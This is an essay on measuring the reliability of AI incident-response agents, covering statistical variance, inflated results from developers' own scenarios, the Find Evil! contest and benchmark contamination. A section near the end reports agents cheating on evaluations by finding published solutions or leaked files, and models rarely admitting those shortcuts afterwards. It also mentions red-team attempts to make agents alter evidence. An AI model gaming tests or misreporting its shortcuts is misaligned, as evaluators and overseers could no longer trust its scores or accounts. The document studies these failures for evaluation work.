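|---|---|---|
| 0 | 794 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.2 | about 390 | ±4.3 points |
| 0.5 | about 220 | ±5.7 points |
| 0.9 | about 140 | ±7.2 points |
| 1 | 129 | ±7.5 points |

Outsiders cannot calculate the true r without results for each case, and it could be well above 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and r averaged 0.90 across 30 models. Its several thousand questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the three leading models. Amazon's variants may be less alike, since some change the attacker's technique as well as the names.

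A tester who has the individual results can calculate clustered standard errors instead of assuming a value for r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) borrowed this method from the social sciences. The calculation uses every pair of cases from the same group and widens the interval if they tend to fall on the same side of the average. The method needs a fair number of groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that it fails on small tests.

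### Once or every time

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents vary across repeated runs of the same test. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then took different approaches.

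An agent's total score can stay nearly the same across runs while its results on individual cases change. In *AgentLens* (2026), the scores from five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times over two weeks and report standard deviations of one to three points, but these figures do not establish that the agent gave the same verdict on the same incident each time.

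Two measures bring this out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Suppose five runs on the payroll case gave these results:

| Finding | Runs that reported it | At least one of two runs | Both of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder created "UpdateCheck" | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The archive left the network | 3 of 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
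| The intruder deleted the archive | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

Five runs form ten possible pairs. In one pair, both runs missed the archive leaving the network, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. In three pairs, both runs found it, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3.

In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on average. Over five runs, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once and 15.5 per cent every time. If it had had the same 34.4 per cent chance of solving every task on each run, those figures would have been about 88 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Chance therefore affects the results, but much of the agent's success and failure repeats from run to run.

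Those models are fairly old, and some newer agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model completed 42 of 50 computer-use tasks in all five runs and failed the same six every time. Allowing it five attempts instead of one raised its score only from 87.2 to 88.0 per cent. But in *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easier planning problems at least once in three runs and only 7 in all three. None of these tests involved forensic evidence, and their results differ so much that a tester has to measure each investigating agent separately.

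An incident responder needs an agent that succeeds on every run. A programmer can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes the software's tests, but a responder with five incident reports has no comparable test to identify the complete one. Publishing only an agent's best run therefore overstates how well it will work for a responder. Combining all five reports would recover more findings, but it would also include the false ones from every run, so it makes sense only if someone has time to check them.

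How consistent an agent needs to be depends on who acts on its report. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They ran 15 models five times on two general benchmarks and found that consistency had improved little over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen.

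Their measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 0 for a task the agent solves half the time and 1 for a task it always or never solves. An investigator that can't read browser history will miss that evidence in every run and still score 1 on tasks that depend on it, so this measure is useful only alongside recall.

### More runs or more incidents

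Running an investigator ten times on the same incident shows how much its results vary on that incident, but not how it performs on other kinds of incident. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Testers often confuse the two, and buyers usually want to know the generalised accuracy.

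Suppose an investigator's average recall varies between incidents with a standard deviation of B = 20 points, and between runs on the same incident with a standard deviation of W = 10 points. With n incidents and k runs of each, the standard error (the typical error of the average) for similar incidents is

√(B²/n + W²/(nk))

For the tested incidents alone, the first term disappears.

| Test | Standard error for these incidents | Standard error for similar incidents |
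|---|---|---|
| 10 incidents, one run each | 3.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 10 incidents, ten runs each | 1.0 point | 6.4 points |
| 100 incidents, one run each | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |

The last two tests both take 100 runs. Repeating the ten incidents makes the score look precise but leaves most of the uncertainty about new incidents. Even a million runs of each incident would leave an error of 6.3 points.

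Whether scores vary more between questions or between repeated runs of the same question depends on the task. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies. A tester would gain more from adding questions to the first set and from repeating runs on the second.

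Incidents take a lot of work to build, so many testers will have only a few. A sensible plan is to run each incident three to five times, which is enough to expose the unstable findings, and to put the remaining effort into building new incidents. Comparing two versions of an agent on a fixed corpus takes more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis for the 500 software tasks, in which detecting a gain of two points would take about 9 runs and detecting a gain of one point about 36.

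Having an AI judge rate the same answer repeatedly adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each answer in one test set ten times, and the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

### What to hold fixed and record

Repeated runs measure an agent's own variation only if the tester keeps the model version, harness, prompt, tools, time limit and budget the same. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends running several trials per item and publishing a measure of uncertainty. Testers should record the model version, prompts, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. The provider matters because two companies can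 serve the same model with different capabilities. The network's guidance is mainly for tests of models without tools, though the network says much of it applies to agents. NIST's draft guidance, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, covers agents directly.

An agent also needs a budget, because it could otherwise keep searching indefinitely. Kassianik and colleagues set a limit of $2.10 for each attempt at a question and counted any attempt that exceeded it as a failure. The limit covered the model and paid lookups, such as the ownership history of a web domain, but not the log servers or the analyst's time. They also limited the number of lookups and ran each question three times.

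Spending more did not reliably improve the investigation. Opus 4.8 spent $28.80 across the whole exercise and made 603 tool calls, while GPT-5.5 spent $56.42, made 1,481 calls and scored lower. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent, with an interval for the change of −4.9 to +6.9 points. But a tight budget can lower scores. When the researchers replayed the records with a cap of $0.80, GPT-5.5's score fell from 81.0 to 74.1 per cent, while Opus's fell only from 93.9 to 91.3. Reports should therefore state the budget with each score, including a time limit, because a responder may have to act within the hour.

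The same experiment shows how much can change under an unchanged model name. The researchers tested three GPT-5.6 models on 13 July 2026 and again ten days later:

| Model | 13 July | 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 71.2% |

All three fell by more than 12 points, which is hard to attribute to chance when each score averages three runs per question. Between the two rounds of testing, the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, but the provider's systems may also have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. The test logs did not record the account's status, so the researchers had to add it from their own knowledge. Anyone comparing a new investigator with an old one should rerun both in the same week, from the same account, instead of relying on an earlier score.

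## Why a developer's own scenarios overstate reliability

Many published scores for AI investigators come from the agents' own developers. A self-constructed scenario is a test for which the agent's developer made the evidence, answer key or scoring.

In a fourteen-minute demonstration, Rob T. Lee (2026, *SIFT*) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, full control of a forensic workstation and told it to "find evil". A summary of the talk reports 100 per cent accuracy on a computer that Lee had compromised himself. But *The Speed Problem*, the invitation to the Find Evil! contest, admits that Protocol SIFT, the framework Lee demonstrated, "hallucinates more than we'd like". Both statements can be true, because an agent that makes no mistakes on one computer may still make many on others.

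The case for distrusting such results has four premises:

1. The developer chooses the scenario.
2. The same assumptions shape the attack, the agent and the answer key.
3. The developer adjusts the agent until it passes.
4. The developer shows the best run.

If these premises hold, the published score will probably be higher than the agent would get on incidents that other people chose. This can happen even when the developer is honest. The score might not be inflated, though, since a developer might choose an unusually hard scenario. Each premise therefore needs checking against what developers have actually done.

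### Choosing the incident and its surroundings

Suppose an agent's developer has written a good reader for Windows task files but nothing for browser history. When she invents an intrusion, she is more likely to think of a malicious scheduled task than a fake login page that leaves its only trace in the browser, so she ends up testing the part of the agent she has already finished.

*Agentic-DART* (Bang, 2026) describes a Find Evil! entry with a scenario of this kind. In the demonstration case, someone remotely controls a computer through a device plugged into its USB port, and the agent has a function that recognises such devices by their USB identifiers. The case fairly tests whether the function works, but it can't show how the agent would do on an intrusion for which Bang had written no function.

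The developer also chooses how much ordinary activity surrounds the attack. On his own synthetic evidence, Bang measured a recall of 1.0 with no false positives. He then mixed the same attack traces with made-up innocent activity at a ratio of roughly 1 to 30, and the scores did not change. Testing with noise is better than testing without it, but the Windows security log in the noisy version has only 516 events, while LEGION's simulated healthcare network has 600,000. The noise also includes only the innocent activity that its maker thought of.

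Simulated tools can make a scenario even easier, as LEGION's lookup tool did by drawing on the benchmark's ground truth. Some of Bang's functions read logs that someone has already exported to a simpler format, which skips a step where real investigations often go wrong. A script can also stand in for Claude in tests without a paid model. Bang's accuracy script runs the detection functions directly, so the perfect score appears to measure those functions and not Claude's ability to choose among them or interpret their output.

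Developers can use real incidents instead of staging their own. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (2025) describes an agent for Timesketch, a program for exploring timelines of log records. The developers tested the agent on 100 real compromised systems, where real intruders chose the attacks and real users produced the noise. Using real systems removes only part of the problem, because the developers still controlled which systems were included and how the agent was scored.

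### When the attack, the agent and the key agree

A developer who believes that intruders work at night might stage the break-in at 02:14, instruct the agent to look for logins outside office hours, and put "login outside office hours" in the answer key. The agent would get a perfect score, even though it would miss an intruder who logged in at two in the afternoon. The test cannot reveal this flaw because the same belief shaped the scenario, the instructions and the answer key.

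A developer's test can overstate reliability even when the evidence comes from someone else. In *LogPoseSIFT*, amareshhebbar tested another contest entry on SRL-2018, a SANS data set about a compromised company network. The answer key, a list of 14 indicators, is in the developer's own repository. The agent found 13 of them and reported nothing false, which the project's front page presents as "100% precision". All 13 findings come from one case, and even if they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for precision would start at about 75 per cent.

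The agent's log contains a more serious weakness. One of the 14 indicators is a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's programs from the operating system. When the tool that lists running processes returned only a header line, the agent treated this as proof of the rootkit. Two more tools, one that looks for injected code and one that lists the commands that started each program, returned empty results, and the agent marked these as further confirmation.

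The agent inferred a rootkit from an empty process list, but a tool can also return an empty list when it can't read the memory image properly. A deeper scan found 87 processes missing from the ordinary list, which suggests a tool failure, because a rootkit normally has reason to hide only its own processes. The agent may still have been right about this computer. But the same reasoning would lead it to report a rootkit on a healthy computer whenever these tools failed, and it gets credit for that reasoning if the answer key lists a rootkit. Testing the agent on a healthy memory image with a deliberately broken tool would expose the fault in minutes.

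### Adjusting the agent until it passes

After the agent's first run on the payroll case, the developer notices that it never opened the firewall log. She adds an instruction to check that log whenever someone creates an archive, and on the next run the agent finds the stolen data leaving the network. The agent is now better at investigating this kind of theft, but the new instruction doesn't apply in the next incident, where the thief copies the files to a USB stick without creating an archive.

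Some adjustments raise the score without improving the agent. Suppose its true recall is 60 per cent, and it makes each of ten expected findings independently with that probability. The developer tries ten wordings of the instructions, running each once, and none of the wordings changes the agent's recall. On average, a single run makes 6 of the 10 findings, while the best of the ten runs makes about 8.3. A developer who keeps the winning wording and reports its score will believe that the wording helped, but several more runs with it would average about 6.

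In VERDICT's work on the Nitroba recording, a real example, most of the changes were proper repairs. After the first run found nothing, the developer fixed the packet limit and the other faults. The developer also changed the scoring program, which had compared the overall similarity of two findings. The new version measures how much of the expected finding the report covers, requires at least half to be covered, and lets each reported finding match only one expected finding.

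These changes are sensible, and the limit on matches makes the scoring stricter. But the first change favours long findings, so the final 5 out of 5 reflects a change in the scoring rule as well as in the agent. The developer reran three other cases to check that the new scorer still failed what it should, a good precaution that other developers could copy.

Once a developer has repaired an agent to handle a particular case, that case can show whether the repair worked, but no longer how well the agent does on cases the developer hasn't studied. The last score before the repairs is better evidence of that, although developers usually leave it out.

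### The arithmetic of the best run

If an agent has probability p of succeeding on a scenario each time it runs, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent succeeds in 60 per cent of runs (p = 0.6), a developer who records five independent runs and shows the best has a 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 chance of having a success to show, although the agent fails 40 per cent of the time. Even if the agent succeeds in only 20 per cent of runs, the chance is 67 per cent.

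The 99 per cent figure applies if the agent has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on this scenario. If 60 per cent is only an average over many scenarios, repeated tries will help less, as they did in the software tests by Bjarnason and colleagues.

Choosing the best run also inflates partial scores. The agent that makes each of ten findings 60 per cent of the time averages 6 findings per run, but the best of five runs will contain about 7.7 on average.

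Published runs of Mulder, the contest's winner, show the effect on real reports. Its developer, Caleb Evans, ran it on NIST's Data Leakage Case three times with each of three models and scored the reports against 20 items from NIST's answers. *mulder* (2026), the software's download page, gives the median and the range for each model. These are the shares of items for which the report stated the exact fact:

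| Model | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 25% |

Kimi K3 looks as good as Opus when only their best runs are compared, but its median score is ten points lower. Each fact is worth five points, so that gap is two facts, and three runs are too few to settle which model is better. Readers can see this only because Evans published every run.

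Developers can choose which models or scenarios to report, as well as which runs. Evans left nine weaker models out of his table, including three that never stated more than 5 per cent of the facts exactly. He names all nine, so a reader knows that Mulder's results depend heavily on the model. A developer who dropped them without saying so would give the impression that the harness works with almost any model.

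### What the contest's scores can show

Two results from Find Evil! seem to confirm the argument, though they come from different agents and different tests. SANS Institute reports that the fourth-placed agent, also called FindEvil, had a recall of 98.6 per cent on a set of 552 test attacks, which would mean about eight misses. Luke Pearson, a judge, ran another agent, Mulder, on a disk image of his own and reported that it found 119 of 143 artefacts, or 83 per cent.

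The 15-point gap proves very little because the two figures come from different agents on different evidence, and an "attack" may be a much smaller thing to find than an "artefact". Neither figure comes with a count of false findings. SANS does not identify who built the 552 attacks. It mentions them together with a suite of 102 security tests, which suggests that the team built both, but this is a guess.

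A better comparison would use one agent on both kinds of evidence. The contest entries come close to this in two cases:

| Agent | Evidence | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-DART | Developer's own synthetic files | Developer | Recall 100%, no false positives |
| Agentic-DART, version 0.5.3 | NIST's Hacking Case | Developer | 1 of 10 findings |
| Agentic-DART, version 0.5.4 | NIST's Hacking Case | Developer | 5 of 10 findings |
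| Mulder with Claude Opus 4.6 | NIST's Data Leakage Case | Developer | 9 of 20 facts exactly right; at least related evidence for 19 |
| Mulder | Judge's disk image | Judge | 119 of 143 artefacts |

Bang's results fit this argument. The agent had perfect recall on its developer's synthetic evidence but identified only one of the ten findings in NIST's. Ten findings are a small sample, but if they were independent, the result would still put the true rate below about 45 per cent. Most of the later improvement came from one new function, which reads Windows registry files. Bang says the synthetic and NIST scores measure different things, and he used the misses to decide what to build next.

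Who built the evidence may explain only part of the drop. The Hacking Case is a Windows XP computer from 2004, and Agentic-DART supports Windows 10 and later, so the agent could fail simply because the system is too old. Allowing partial matches also shrinks the drop, since the earlier version then gets 4 of 10 and the later one 8. Still, VERDICT, an unrelated agent, started at 1 of 14 on the same case and reached 7 after similar additions. Developers often seem to learn which file types their agents can't read only when they test on someone else's evidence.

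Mulder's results don't fit the argument. Its developer, Evans, reported a strict score of 45 per cent and a lenient score of 95 per cent, while the judge gave it 83 per cent. The judge published only the total, so we can't tell how exact a match he required or which of Evans's scores is comparable. If the judge was strict, Evans's 45 per cent understates how well Mulder did on outside evidence. Evans also used a case that NIST had built and a demanding rule for matching, so this is hardly a typical self-constructed scenario.

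His count of false positives, which had a median of 10 per cent for Opus, is weaker because it covers only claims that the answer key contradicts. A scorer using only NIST's answers would probably miss the false claim that the manager used CCleaner to destroy evidence, because only NIST's log of acts disproves it.

Using someone else's case doesn't by itself make a test independent, because the model may have already seen the answers. A judge reported that Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, had perfect precision and recall (1.00) on M57, a well-known training case with a public answer key. VERDICT's developer classes one M57 scenario as suitable for practice only, because its published solutions are probably in the models' training data.

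So far, then, the evidence supports the direction of the effect in one agent and leaves its size unknown. Measuring the size would take a fairly simple experiment in which two developers exchange scenarios. If A's agent scores AA on A's scenarios and AB on B's, and B's agent scores BB on B's and BA on A's, then the average advantage of playing at home is

(AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2

Suppose A's agent scores 90 per cent on A's scenarios and 60 on B's, while B's agent scores 85 per cent on B's scenarios and 75 on A's. The agents do 30 and 10 points better on their own developers' scenarios, so the average home advantage is 20 points. A's agent alone would suggest 30, but B's scenarios are harder, and averaging the two gaps cancels out that difference. The result may still be skewed if one agent is unusually weak on a type of evidence that the other developer favours, though such oddities would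 tend to average out across dozens of developers. Find Evil! had 123 finalists, so a future contest could run this experiment with little extra work.

### The precedent of intrusion detection

Researchers who build intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks, have faced this problem before. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested such detectors for DARPA. It simulated the traffic of an air force base, inserted attacks and gave the developers labelled data for training before testing their detectors on new data. Lincoln Laboratory was not evaluating its own detectors, so this was already a better test than one a developer builds for its own system.

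In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, John McHugh (2000) criticised the exercise. His main complaint about the data was that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its simulated background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. A detector could therefore look precise because the simulation lacked the features of real traffic that would have triggered false alarms.

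*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) then identified a concrete flaw in the simulated traffic. Every packet carries a counter that drops by one each time a router passes it on. In the simulation, the values 126 and 253 occurred only in hostile traffic, while most ordinary packets had 127 or 254, probably because the attacking machines were one step further away on the test network. A detector could use that number to spot attacks without learning anything about how they work. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the five detection methods they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

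This comes closer to measuring the effect than anything available for AI investigators, because the methods stayed the same and only the background changed. But it concerns unrealistic evidence, not the developer's choice of evidence.

Researchers kept using the data long after these criticisms, partly because they had little else they could share. KDD Cup 99, a data set derived from the 1998 exercise, became a standard test. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee and colleagues (2009) found that about three quarters of its records were duplicates. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why organisations so rarely used machine-learning detectors when researchers kept publishing good results for them. They answered partly that real traffic is enormously varied and mistakes have serious consequences. They also considered sound evaluation one of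 the hardest parts of the work, and urged researchers to find out why a detector succeeds instead of stopping at its score.

Newer data sets fixed some of these faults and introduced others. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) audited CICIDS2017, a popular successor, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. They found errors in its attack simulation, packet grouping and labelling, and correcting them changed more than 20 per cent of the records. Detectors did better on the corrected version, so bad test data can also understate reliability.

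Auditing has improved most since 1999. Researchers now publish corrected data sets and lists of known pitfalls, though their habits change slowly. Arp and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three common pitfalls in every one. The same kind of flaw appears in tests of AI agents. In the alert benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, for example, two detection rules gave away nearly all the attacks.

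The evidence used to test an AI investigator can be full of giveaways even when an independent tester produces it. But outsiders could find the flaws in the DARPA data because the data were public, and they can't do the same for a scenario that a developer keeps private.

### What developers can say in reply

The first good reason for developers to build their own scenarios is that they could hardly work without them. Corelight, which makes network monitoring software, says that when the answers are known, a developer can check whether the model found the right computer and took the right next step, compare several models, and then improve the harness. Live incidents rarely allow this because nobody has the answers.

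Known answers are also necessary for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. VERDICT has nine small synthetic cases for this purpose. In one, a harmless event log must produce no findings, and in another, a suspicious scheduled task must produce exactly one, labelled as a hypothesis. An agent should pass such tests every time, so a perfect score is unremarkable. VERDICT's documentation keeps these tests separate from its accuracy scores, which come from public cases. A developer who advertises regression results as accuracy scores overstates the agent's reliability.

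A developer's scenario can also be harder than a public one, because developers know their agents' weaknesses and an honest developer can target them. TRUDI, the runner-up in Find Evil!, received an incident briefing with planted indicators. It ran a command to look for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing. NIST's Hacking Case can't test whether an agent will reject a misleading briefing, because its briefing names the right suspect. But outsiders can't easily judge how difficult a scenario is, and a developer who has spent weeks on one may sincerely overrate its difficulty. Having a second agent or a human examiner work the same case would give readers a result to compare.

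The reply about new attacks is the strongest. Bang's agent can look for a type of attack from March 2026, in which someone tampered with litellm, a Python package for calling language models. NIST's two cases date from 2004 and 2015 and contain nothing like it. Until someone else publishes a suitable case, the developer's own scenario may be the only test available, and a company worried about that attack would be foolish to ignore the result.

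These replies justify building the scenarios, but they don't make the scores comparable with scores from outside evidence. Most developers who give these replies would probably agree.

### Disclosure that makes a result usable

A self-constructed result becomes useful when a reader can tell which of the four premises apply to it. The report form for the payroll case already has room for versions, runs and individual findings. A developer who tests her own agent should add a few lines:

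| What to disclose | Invented example for the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Who made each part | The developer staged the intrusion and wrote the key; an outside analyst scored the reports |
| First score | 4 of 10 findings, before any changes |
| Changes after seeing the result | Two new file readers and one new instruction; none to the key or the scoring |
| All runs since the last change | 6, 5, 7, 6 and 6 of 10 findings |
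| Scenarios and models left out | One scenario, on which the agent found 2 of 9 findings |
| Ordinary activity | Two weeks of real logs from one office computer |
| Simulated parts | The address lookup service; the model and the forensic tools were real |

The first score and the list of changes matter most because they are the hardest for an outsider to reconstruct. A report of only the best run would show 7 findings. With the first score and the changes, a reader can see that the agent went from 4 findings to about 6 after repairs aimed at this case, and can expect something nearer 4 on an unfamiliar incident of similar difficulty.

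Some developers already disclose much of this. Evans publishes every report, log and scorecard for the three models in his table, and Bang reports the score of 1 in 10 alongside the perfect one. Begimher and colleagues, who built the attacks, the key and the agent for SIR-Bench, report averages over ten runs and how often their labellers agreed. Averaging avoids the problem of reporting only the best run, but the attacks, key and agent still share assumptions that only someone outside Amazon could check.

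Admitting mistakes seems to have helped teams in Find Evil!. According to SANS Institute, teams that documented their own misses consistently beat teams that claimed flawless accuracy. Developers may still fear losing customers if they admit to a poor first score. The Find Evil! judges were practising incident responders who had time to read the documentation. A buyer comparing two headline figures on a web page may not reward candour in the same way, unless buyers start routinely asking for the first score.

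## Independent testers and unseen evidence

A buyer who does not want to depend on a developer's candour needs a test that someone else built and ran. The largest so far is Find Evil!, the contest that Mulder won. Rob T. Lee started it after the RSA conference, where he demonstrated a prototype he had built over a weekend. In SANS Institute's announcement of the winners, he says that most such harnesses have had little testing and need the equivalent of car crash tests.

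### Find Evil! in three rounds

Entrants had from 15 April to 15 June 2026 to turn Protocol SIFT into an agent that could investigate without human help. The SANS Institute required eight items from each team, including the source code, a short video, a report on the agent's errors, and logs that linked every finding to the tool run that produced it. SANS eliminated any team that left one out. From 4,413 registered participants, it received 291 submissions, of which 123 qualified for judging.

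The 90 judges were practising incident responders. They first ran the entries on case data, producing 1,775 evaluations (about 14 per finalist) and more than 10,000 scores on separate criteria. They then attacked the safeguards, trying to make the agents alter evidence or run unauthorised commands. Before naming the winners in August, they reran finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced the findings back to the raw artefacts. According to SANS Institute, the judges did not count claims they could not regenerate.

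The reruns matter most for reliability because SANS had given all entrants sample disk and memory images to practise on, and an agent could have done well on those but badly on anything else.

### What the judges measured and what SANS concluded

Almost all 123 finalists blocked the attempts to alter evidence. Protocol SIFT++, for example, refused all 14 attempts, and the hash of its evidence stayed the same. The SANS Institute concludes from results like these that fabrication was "effectively ruled out". That goes too far, because read-only access protects the evidence but does not stop an agent from reporting something false about it.

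The winners' second safeguard rejects any finding that does not point to a real file, line or hash. This prevents invented artefacts, but an agent can still misread a real one. Protocol SIFT++ once confirmed a rootkit, then reran its tools and withdrew the finding because a tool had misinterpreted the computer's memory. The false finding had already passed the check for real artefacts, and SANS does not report how many other false findings passed it and were never withdrawn.

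Teams that documented their misses did well, which SANS also presents as a victory for honesty. But under the contest's instructions, documented failures counted as "signal, not weakness", so the judges may just have been following the rules. The result doesn't show that these teams built more accurate agents.

An outsider would need the scores for each case to judge accuracy. SANS says its method is public and refers readers to the contest's website for full results, but neither its results page nor its press release gives scores from the reruns, an answer key or a description of the unseen evidence. The best-known figure, Mulder's 119 of 143 artefacts, comes from one judge's own disk image. If SANS kept scores from the reruns, it could compare each agent's results on unseen evidence with those its developer had reported. That comparison would be far better evidence about self-constructed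 scenarios than the few results available now.

SANS has a stake in the winners' reputation. It supplied the framework they had to extend, and it distributes winning agents with its SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic tools. Its press release says that all five are already installed, while its results page says that the top two will be. The runner-up's developer belongs to a SANS programme, and the judges SANS quotes include a SANS Fellow and a SANS instructor. None of this shows that the judging was unfair, and anyone can run the agents because they are open source. One judge took less than a minute to reproduce a finalist's claim that its findings contained no contradictions, but a reproducible result can still be wrong.

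### Judging from screenshots

Cyber Triage ran a much smaller challenge in 2026, and its difficulties show why it was worth requiring logs in Find Evil!. To keep the work light, Cyber Triage asked only for screenshots and a short description. It planned a public vote on the best success and the best disaster.

The judges dropped the vote because they could not evaluate the entries fairly. They often could not tell whether the results in a screenshot were accurate, and sometimes they noticed problems that the entrant had missed. One entrant caught a false finding, Gemini's mistake about the letters "DC", which made the judges wonder how many other entries contained false findings that nobody had noticed. They had no way to find out, so the challenge cannot be used to estimate how often these systems are wrong.

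One entry included a small controlled test. Its makers added the name of a nonexistent file to the prompt to see whether the model would treat it as evidence. The response mentioned the file but left it out of the timeline. A single trial proves little, but entrants can run this kind of test without an outside answer key because they know the file doesn't exist.

### Two ways to know the answer already

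NIST can publish its disk images together with the answers because a conventional tool does not learn from them. A manufacturer might adjust a product to suit the images, but a tool like dd copies a disk the same way whether or not the expected result is online. A language model, however, may have been trained on the published answers, or it may look them up during the test. Both kinds of exposure are called contamination.

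CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for when an agent gets hold of the answer during the test. This can happen even if the test is newer than the model and the agent has no internet access. CAISI once found that agents had taken the answer to a security task from an accidentally included configuration file. In a forensic test, the equivalent would be a disk image that still contained the script used to stage the intrusion.

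The best measurements of how often agents look up answers come from capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the competitor must find a hidden piece of text. Many have published solutions. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported for CAISI that an agent had succeeded by finding a solution online in at least 0.3 per cent of the logs from one set of challenges.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more. They gave 22 models web search and 23 challenges from the same set, under three versions of the instructions:

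| Instructions | Passes | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule against cheating | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| A rule against it | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| A strict rule with a warning of automatic failure | 185 | 174 | 11 |

The middle row covers only 21 models because one run failed. With no rule, 37 per cent of the passes involved cheating. The figure comparable to CAISI's 0.3 per cent is 15 per cent (78 of 506 attempts), which is still much higher. The later study used newer models and gave them dedicated search tools, which probably explains part of the difference.

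A model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges with no rule, only 8 of them without cheating, but with the ordinary rule it passed 20, all without cheating. Anthropic found something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. It flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8. Because marking every looked-up answer as a failure would underestimate some models, it is better to block the source and repeat the test.

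The effect on scores also depends on the subject. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that answer medical questions using web search. In one older set of exam questions, the main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Yet the paper estimates that such leaks raised scores by at most 4 per cent in any set. Leaks were rare in the hardest sets, and in the easier ones the agent already knew most of the answers.

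Testers can avoid both kinds of contamination by using unpublished problems. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five live security competitions. The agents solved 6.3 per cent of the live problems and 14.4 per cent of those in an older public collection. The live problems may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. The models were already old when the results came out, and current ones would do better on both sets.

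Testers cannot rely on an agent to say whether it cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked had attempted some disallowed shortcut. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating and recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts. Some public rankings now require developers to submit transcripts. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* requires a full log of every successful run and gives a score of zero to any run in which the agent found the solution online.

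### The perfect score on M57

The judge who reported Protocol SIFT++'s perfect score called its test "the M57 case". At least two cases have M57 in their names, and SANS does not specify which one the team used. Digital Corpora's *2009-M57-Patents* follows a fictional company for four weeks, with daily images of every computer. Digital Corpora's *2009 M57-Jean* consists of one executive's laptop, from which a spreadsheet of salaries somehow reached a competitor's website.

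Digital Corpora, which publishes the Jean case, warns that solutions are all over the internet and that the case is suitable only for self-study. In 2015 Bajpai replaced his published solution with hints because universities were using the case in their courses, but by then anyone could have copied the solution. If a model was trained on a large part of the web, its training data probably includes some account of who took the spreadsheet and how.

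The perfect score could reflect an excellent investigation, a remembered solution or a mixture of the two. The safeguard that ties each finding to a real artefact doesn't rule out memory, because an agent that remembers the solution can go straight to the right email, cite it properly and pass every check on its evidence. It can do all this without searching for the evidence, which is the hard part of a new case.

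Three further tests would help to separate memory from skill:

| Test | Result that suggests memory | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the briefing but no evidence | It describes the solution anyway | Seeing the evidence might still jog its memory |
| Stage the case again with new names, dates and file names | The score drops, or the old names turn up in the report | The model might recognise the plot |
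| Stage the case again with a different culprit or method | It reports the old solution | Very little, if the new version is equally hard |

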